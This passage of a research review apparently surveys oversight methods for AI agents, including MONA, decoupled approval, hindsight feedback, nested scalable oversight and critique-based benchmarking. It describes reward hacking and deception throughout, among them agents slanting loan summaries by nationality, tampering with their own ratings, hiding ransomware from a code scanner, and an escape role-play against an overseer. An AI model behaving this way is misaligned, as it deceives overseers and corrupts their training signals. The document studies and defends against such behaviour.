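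Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hack returned even though training was still myopic. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions varied with that tone.

Agents under ordinary training had learned a similar trick, as two of their summaries of the same applicant show. She earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which left her $355. When the application gave her nationality as Welsh, which in this data meant the correct decision was to accept, the agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it gave her nationality as English, which meant the correct decision was to reject, the agent wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Neither summary contains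 anything a nationality monitor would catch.

Suppose the frozen model decides correctly 60% of the time with neutral summaries and 90% of the time with slanted ones. If a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one earns −1, the average approval is 0.2 for neutral summaries and 0.8 for slanted ones, so training on approval alone teaches the agent to slant its summaries. The agent only needs the frozen model to be predictable, and an overseer who finishes the task personally may be predictable too.

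### Rating an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different problem, in which an action interferes with its own rating. For example, an agent might press a button that raises whatever score its supervisor enters. If the rating arrives after the action, this is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent.

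Decoupled approval has the policy draw two actions independently at every step. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other with its long-term consequences in mind. Training then adjusts the probability of the rated action. Like MONA, the method trains on far-sighted ratings one step at a time.

Suppose that honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, that tampering adds 10 to any rating received, and that the policy currently chooses each action half the time.

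| Action rated | Rating it deserves | Average rating if the agent also carries out this action | Average rating under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

When the agent carries out the action that the supervisor rates, tampering wins by nine points. Under decoupled approval, both actions receive the extra 10 points half the time, so honest work keeps its one-point lead. The general argument has the same form. Let *k* be the rated action, δ(*k*) the rating it deserves, *c* the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(*k*) the change to the policy that makes *k* more likely. The average update is

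E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) × ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) × ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last term can be split this way because the two actions are independent. It equals zero because the gradients ∇log π(*k*) cancel out when averaged over the policy's choices. On average, then, the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

The proof requires tampering to raise every rating by the same amount. If it added 10 points only to ratings of tampering, tampering would average 5 and work would average 1, and the agent would learn to tamper. Persuasion probably works more like this, since an argument that convinces a supervisor to favor one plan doesn't make the other plans look better. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet the requirement.

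They tested the method in a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. The ratings came from an accurate formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a supervisor who makes mistakes.

A simpler protection is to have the supervisor rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because the agent would have to wait for its supervisor at every step.

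### Whether raters should see the outcome

Sycophancy works partly because people rate a reply before they find out what happens if they follow it. A shopper may be pleased to hear that a camera is waterproof, rate the assistant highly, and learn only later that the camera isn't waterproof. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters simulated outcomes before they rated the advice. In simulations of three advice-giving tasks and in experiments with people, this hindsight feedback produced more useful advice than immediate feedback did, and users remained satisfied. Hindsight feedback therefore helps with sycophancy, which MONA does not address.

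Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback reintroduces the incentive for multi-step hacks, and they cite the frozen-model experiment as an example. For very capable models, they think it is safer to rely on foresight and to use other methods, such as debate, against single-step hacks.

The two results are compatible because only the shopping outcome was a good measure. The assistant can't change whether the shopper's camera survives the water, so the outcome exposes the false claim. In the loan task, the outcome counted decisions based on nationality as correct. Outcomes are worth showing to raters when they measure what the designers want and the agent can't influence the measurement. The second condition becomes harder to meet as an agent takes more actions before anyone rates it. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of long tasks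 with many stages.

A simulated outcome has one advantage over a real one. Filan imagined an agent that makes a chemical which leaves its rater woozy and inclined to give high ratings. Lindner replied that someone who watched a simulation of this would be more sceptical than someone who had already taken the chemical. This only helps if the simulation shows what led to the high rating as well as the rating itself.

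### A learned approver in the gridworld

In Camera Dropbox, the MONA team computed approval from a policy that had already solved the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approvers that had to learn from examples. It is a pilot study by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on records of play. One estimated the probability that a move came from a run that ended as the designers intended, and the other estimated the probability that it came from a run that ended in a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best version, Heath also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities to match how often the predicted result occurs.

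| Training | Intended behaviour | Hacking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA, perfect approver | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best learned approver | 11.9% | 0.0% | About 88% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. Only the last row comes from a new run.

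The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is a loss of capability rather than a safety failure, which would have shown up as hacking. This agent usually pushed in no box. Its average score on the designers' measure was −0.363, compared with −0.50 for an agent that wandered until the 50-move limit.

The absence of hacking isn't evidence of safety either, because an agent that can barely push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage a longer plan. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Heath notes that with more training, the agent might have learned the task or the hack, and suggests that the approver may have been too weak to teach anything.

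Another problem with the design is that one of the classifiers learned to recognise hacks from labelled examples, while MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognise the hack. A successful full-length run would therefore show that an imperfect approver can teach the task, but not what happens when the approver has never seen the hack.

### How long a step should be

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or some response that it could act on. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, but a developer can also treat several of these units as one step.

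MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside a single step. In the earlier invented example, honest tests led to a total reward of 1.4 and weak tests to 1.7. If the developer treated writing the tests and writing the program as one step, MONA would train on those totals and favour the weak tests, as ordinary training does.

Shorter steps are safer but take more work to oversee. An eight-hour task needs eight approvals if each step lasts an hour, and 480 if each lasts a minute. The overseer also has to judge smaller fragments of work, whose value depends more on what comes later.

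Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that nobody could undo. For example, an overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of judging its result after a day. To choose the length, developers would have to work out what harm the model could do in a given time and test how accurately overseers judge work of different lengths. Critiques or debate could make longer steps acceptable by helping the overseer judge them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the safe length may be very short for agents far more capable than people, and that nobody knows how short.

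### Looking several steps ahead

A developer can also keep the steps short and let training count rewards a limited distance ahead. Farquhar and colleagues call this *M*-step myopia. In the notation used for MONA's objective, training maximises

E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ × *r*ᴵ(*sⱼ*, π(*sⱼ*)) + *r*ᴬ(*sₖ*, π(*sₖ*))], where the sum runs over *j* = *i*, …, *i* + *M*, and *k* = *i* + *M* + 1.

The agent gets credit for the immediate rewards from the current step and the next *M* steps, and the overseer's approval replaces all later rewards. A small *M* is close to MONA, and an *M* that reaches the end of the task gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

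With a sharp cut-off at *M* = 10, a reward 20 steps away doesn't count at all. If a developer instead shrank later rewards gradually, with γ at 0.9, that reward would count for about 12% of its value, and a large enough one could still make a hack worth preparing.

Even so, distant rewards can influence the agent indirectly. If training looks one step ahead, the third reward affects what the agent learns to do at the second step, and that behaviour affects how much credit the first step receives. Farquhar and colleagues find the effect hard to predict but expect it to do less harm than optimising for the distant reward directly.

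They also varied the difficulty of the hack in Camera Dropbox. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, it could look further ahead before it started hacking. The longest safe horizon therefore depends on how many moves the easiest hack takes. The runs with noisy approval showed that the shortest useful horizon depends on the approver. Nobody knows the length of the easiest hack in a real task, so the developer should guess low. A better approver helps because it lets the developer choose a shorter horizon without losing much performance.

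### Persuasive answers and surprising moves

The most obvious objection to MONA is that it does not prevent a single persuasive wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, but reply that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix than multi-step ones. They are easier. Even so, the raters in Wen and colleagues' study judged only single answers and still missed many errors, so MONA has to be combined with other methods that address single-step hacks.

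A second drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies if the overseer can't see their value. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

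Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this too pessimistic. Commentators found the move strange but took it seriously once they saw it, so a strong enough approver might have rewarded it. Some of the new opening moves Go programs discovered are harder to judge, because people see their point only after playing them forward about ten moves. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate such a move before rating it. Filan proposed measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and seeing how far it surpasses that player.

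Go also makes MONA's disadvantage look larger than it would be in many other tasks. Go's reward is exactly right, so a baffling strategy that wins is good. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack. The overseer can't tell which, and MONA gives up both kinds of strategy.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Ngo also argued in the 2020 post that myopic training gives up a lot of performance for little safety. When an assistant sends an email, ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply before rewarding or penalising the assistant, and the training process determines how much credit the email deserves. Under myopic training, the overseer has to predict how the email will be received.

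The overseer could wait for the reply before approving the email, but that would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their list of constructions.

Ngo argued that an overseer who approves whatever they expect to lead to a good result gives the agent much the same incentives as a reward for the result. Defenders of myopic training reply that the overseer can also object to how the agent gets the result. If an agent is rewarded for gathering berries, it gets the same reward for stealing them as for picking them. An overseer who foresees the theft can refuse to approve it, however many berries it would bring in. This reply is convincing when the overseer understands the agent's method, but it fails in cases like Filan's company.

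Ngo also argued that training a model myopically doesn't make it think myopically, and Farquhar and colleagues agree.

Lindner remarks that RLHF on single replies is already close to MONA. The team regards this similarity as a point in favour of RLHF over training agents on the final results of long tasks. MONA adds a way to extend this to agents, including the option of optimising for real rewards over a few steps before relying on approval. Because the two methods are similar, MONA also has RLHF's known problems. Raters who consistently prefer confident or flattering answers will probably prefer confident or flattering plans too.

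### When to use the method

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. Those systems were much weaker than today's, so the conditions behind the recommendation are more useful than the recommendation itself.

MONA becomes more valuable when outcomes are hard to measure and nobody can confidently judge the agent's steps for safety and quality. It may also be worth using before then for a single safety property, if even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor can't be trusted to catch them all. If models seem able to copy themselves and run independently, Farquhar and colleagues think developers should assume that some important hacks will escape detection or resist correction. At that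 point MONA may be necessary, though not sufficient.

Farquhar and colleagues worry mainly about using a monitor's verdict as a training signal. They imagine an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers that it can email people ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developer then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to penalise whatever the scanner detects, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, even if the overseer has never thought about compression. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

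A developer should also check whether ordinary training produces the hack at all. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both MONA and ordinary training produced safe policies. The team has since said MONA might be needed for automated alignment research, because success there is hard to specify and a model might have to help define the standard people use to judge its work.

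## What happens as models outgrow their judges

Critiques, debate and step-by-step approval all give the judge something small to check, such as a failing input, a disputed claim or the next step of a plan. As models improve, even these small judgments may become too hard. Most experiments used tasks with an answer key and judges only somewhat weaker than the model being judged, so they provide little evidence about how quickly these methods stop helping as the gap widens.

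### Long, specialised and contested tasks

A task can be too hard for a judge because it is long, specialised or contested. On a long task, the judge could check any one part but not all of them. On a specialised task, the judge can read everything but lacks the knowledge to follow it. On a contested task, more time and training wouldn't settle the answer, because experts would still disagree.

| Difficulty | Example | What experiments have covered |
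|---|---|---|
| Long | A proof with thousands of steps | Articles of about 5,000 tokens and short programs |
| Specialised | A graduate-level chemistry problem | Many tests in science, mathematics and code, all with known answers |
| No agreed answer | Whether a research plan is promising | Almost nothing that measures the judge's errors |

The evidence is therefore mostly about specialised tasks whose answers were already known. The 5,000-token articles are hardly long, since a person can read one in about a quarter of an hour. For very long arguments, there are theorems but no large experiment, and the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved. For contested tasks, researchers can't count false positives, and the team at Meta and Yale found that a stronger model's scores are a poor substitute.

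### How oversight changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put a number on the gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The team used each model's ChatbotArena rating to measure its general ability. They then had 14 models play four games against each other and gave each model two more ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the opponent trying to get past the overseer.

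In the debate game, a model argued assigned sides of a question for three rounds, and the overseer had to pick the true side. In the party game Mafia, five villagers had to work out which player was secretly eliminating them. In the code game, the overseer looked for a fault the opponent had hidden in a program. In the last game, a role-play, one model tried to escape from a fictional AI company and another tried to stop it.

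| Game | What happened as general ability rose | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters stayed about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | Opponents improved much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | Overseers improved, opponents stayed about level | 9.4% |

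A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so debate's 51.7% success rate means that the judge learned next to nothing from the debate. The other games have much lower success rates, but random play in them almost never wins. Success generally fell further as the gap widened, and in debate it levelled off at about 50%.

The ratings are somewhat encouraging about debate, because stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The result depended mainly on the judge's own ability, presumably because a better liar faced a better opponent. The code result is also partly reassuring. Stronger models wrote more hidden faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot than the working faults of weaker models.

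Engels and colleagues extrapolated all four percentages for a 400-point gap from their fitted lines, because the strongest model in the study, a version of ChatGPT-4o, was only 274 points above the weakest. The debate lines are based on 20 questions per dataset. The opponents were also prompted rather than trained against these overseers, and a judge's weaknesses matter most when a model trains against it.

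### A chain of small gaps

A large capability gap between overseer and model can be split into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if the oversight succeeds, becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the model the developer wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and their percentages in the table are already based on the best number of steps for each game.

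Suppose that general ability helps overseers and opponents equally. Let *G* be the total gap, *n* the number of steps, and *A* the overseer's advantage in the game when both players have the same general ability. All the steps have to succeed, so

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*) / 400))]ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to an invented gap of 800 points, with and without an advantage of 400 points for the overseer.

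| Steps | Points per step | Chance of each step succeeding, with the advantage | Chance of the whole chain succeeding, with the advantage | Whole chain, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

Smaller steps are safer, but each one adds another chance to fail. A chain of them helps only if the kind of oversight used favours the overseer when overseer and opponent are equally able. With that advantage, four steps are much better than one, although the chain still fails two times in three. If the overseer lacks it, every added step makes failure more likely.

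The calculation also assumes that a model that passes one step is fit to oversee the next, but winning a game against a model shows only that the overseer caught it that time. The formula multiplies the steps as if they were independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. An overseer with a consistent blind spot could pass it on to the model it trains, which would then overlook the same fault in its successor. Engels and colleagues didn't run such a chain with real models, so these problems remain untested.

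### Advisers who settle their own disagreement

In a debate, a weak judge has to choose between two arguments that may both be over its head. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried having the stronger models resolve the disagreement themselves:

1. Two consultants answer a question independently, and each writes an argument for its answer.
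2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or inference on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each states its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree or have used five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and decides.

The team used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one consultant started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The judges were two small models that could answer few of the questions alone, and the team hid nothing from them.

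| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. These judges did no better than chance with debate, which fits the Elo estimates. They did much better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but slightly worse on average than if they had ignored the discussion and trusted the stronger consultant.

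For one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the team also varied the judge. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues explain that weak judges find an agreed answer easier to verify, while stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments.

The weak judges don't seem to have verified much. When the consultants agreed, which they nearly always did, the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. On one of the three question sets, both small judges scored 64.7% with disagreement resolution, whereas in debate one scored 52.0% and the other 68.3%. The choice of judge matters little in this collaborative method because the judge has almost nothing to decide. That helps when the judge would otherwise have guessed, but it wastes the ability of a judge who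 could have followed the debate. Elasky and colleagues saw the same deference in judges reading critiques.

The discussion did help, however. The team reran the comparison on samples where trusting either consultant would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% and beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions. The discussion failed to help only on the hardest question set, Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, where it led them to the right answer just 34% to 36% of the time.

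A judge couldn't have recognised those cases from the consultants' stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues attribute the method's successes to good calibration. They report squared errors of about 0.07 to 0.14 when a consultant ended a turn with the right answer, and 0.41 to 0.55 when it ended with the wrong one. But they counted "high" confidence as 75%, so a consultant that always claimed high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The real consultants' scores were close to these, so they were nearly as confident when wrong as when right.

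The experiment involved no training, and the method assumes honest consultants. Rewarding consultants for agreement would bring back the risk of collusion that led Irving and colleagues to make debate zero-sum. Jiang and colleagues consider both methods similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but debate at least rewards the opponent for objecting. Disagreement resolution is therefore better suited to getting advice from models that are already trying to be right than to supplying a training reward. It also needs an initial disagreement, so it cannot detect a mistake that both consultants share from the start.

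### Objections that come with evidence

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for comparing models on problems that no person can fully check. An objection counts only if it comes with a witness, meaning evidence that a verifier with limited time can check by looking at a small part of the answer. A counterexample, a failing test or an algebra error in a specified line would qualify.

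A critic can complain that the answer contains a specific error, that the question itself is defective, or that the answer is too obscure to check. An answer is obscure if, for example, it asserts a major claim without justification or depends on a computation too long to verify. An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic makes a valid complaint against it. Marro and colleagues caution that this shows only that nobody proved the answer wrong, not that it is correct.

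In ordinary rating, the policy has to win the judge's approval. Under this rule, the answer stands unless the critic proves an error, and a vague suspicion isn't enough. The critic can also complain that an answer is obscure, so the policy can't win by being impenetrable and must first set out its answer in a form that somebody can check.

The detailed rules of the paper's experiment show where each burden falls.

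| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The critic identifies a real error, and the policy then fixes it | The critic wins |
| The answer is wrong, but the critic names the wrong fault | The policy wins |
| The critic makes several objections, and one of them is sound | The critic wins |
| The objection concerns only notation or presentation | The policy wins |
| A crucial step has no justification to check | The critic wins |
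| The adjudicators can't decide | Neither wins, and the case is dropped |

These rules make sense for ranking models, but some would cause problems in a training reward. The rule in the second row rewards a wrong answer whenever the critic misdiagnoses it. This could become more common as policies improve, since Saunders and colleagues found that the flaws in better models' answers were harder to point out. The rule in the third row encourages a critic to raise many objections in case one is sound. Marro and colleagues reject critiques with too many claims and did not see this behavior, but their critics weren't learning from the outcomes.

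The complaint of obscurity also has a drawback. It depends on what the verifier can check within its budget, so as a policy becomes more capable than the verifier, more of its correct answers will be impossible to check in time. Training would then favour answers that the judge can follow over better ones that it can't, much as MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. The complaint may also stop some obfuscated arguments, but only by rejecting sound arguments of the same length.

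In the experiment, eight models set each other questions in 44 areas of mathematics. The model that wrote a question also had to answer it, and the question was used only if the other models found no error in that answer. When one model criticised another's answer, the two could argue about it before a panel of the remaining models. Unanimous verdicts were final, and people with advanced degrees decided the rest. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' scores in mathematics competitions.

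Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with weak models, and the ranking barely changed. They conclude that a weak verifier can judge claims about much stronger models. By GPT-5.4's grading, the weaker GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet 95% of its verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. People had settled only 44 of about 620 disputes over answers, so replacing them couldn't change the ranking much. The panels also upheld 566 of the 576 claims on which they were unanimous, so a verifier that upheld every claim would have matched them on 98% of those.

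Any developer without an answer key could use one of the paper's checks, which looks for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% in pairs of the strongest models. The low rate for the strongest models doesn't show that their answers were right, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

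The method has been tried only in mathematics, where a single counterexample can settle a dispute. Marro and colleagues warn against extending it to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis, where a flawed answer may contain no line that anyone can prove wrong.

### Persuasion where nobody can check

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared how well frontier models and people change listeners' minds on policy questions. Its four experiments involved 6,923 listeners, and the human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Each listener rated a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again.

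The debaters had helped choose the positions, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. They moved listeners 8.3 points further than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, and the models moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, the debaters practised against the model and saw what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. Models also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

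The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the number of false claims they had read.

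This is strong evidence against having human raters rely on a single persuasive adviser. Raters who can't look things up shouldn't expect to notice false claims, and a human expert arguing the other side probably couldn't keep up with the model, so any opponent should be another model. Among people who answered a follow-up in September 2026, the persuasive effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading does little to protect training, because a rater's verdict enters the training data straight away.

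But the experiments don't show that debate would fail. Each listener heard from one persuader, as in consultancy, and nobody pointed out the false claims. The positions had no agreed answer, so Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how far opinions moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. Listeners also had no reward for being right, which a rater would normally have. Two equally persuasive models might cancel out each other's influence, so that the rater decides on the evidence, or they might make more claims than the rater can check. If each made 37 claims, checking all 74 at a minute each would take more than an hour.

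The result supports limiting how much debaters may write, as Google DeepMind did when its critic began winning by writing more. But the restriction on the persuaders changed both length and speed, so it isn't clear which mattered. An extra rebuttal helped in DeepMind's test with a weakened judge, so cutting text indiscriminately could remove something useful. Nobody has yet repeated the persuasion experiment with a second model arguing the other side. Testing this on specialised questions with known answers, with and without a word limit, would show whether an opponent protects human raters or only doubles their reading.
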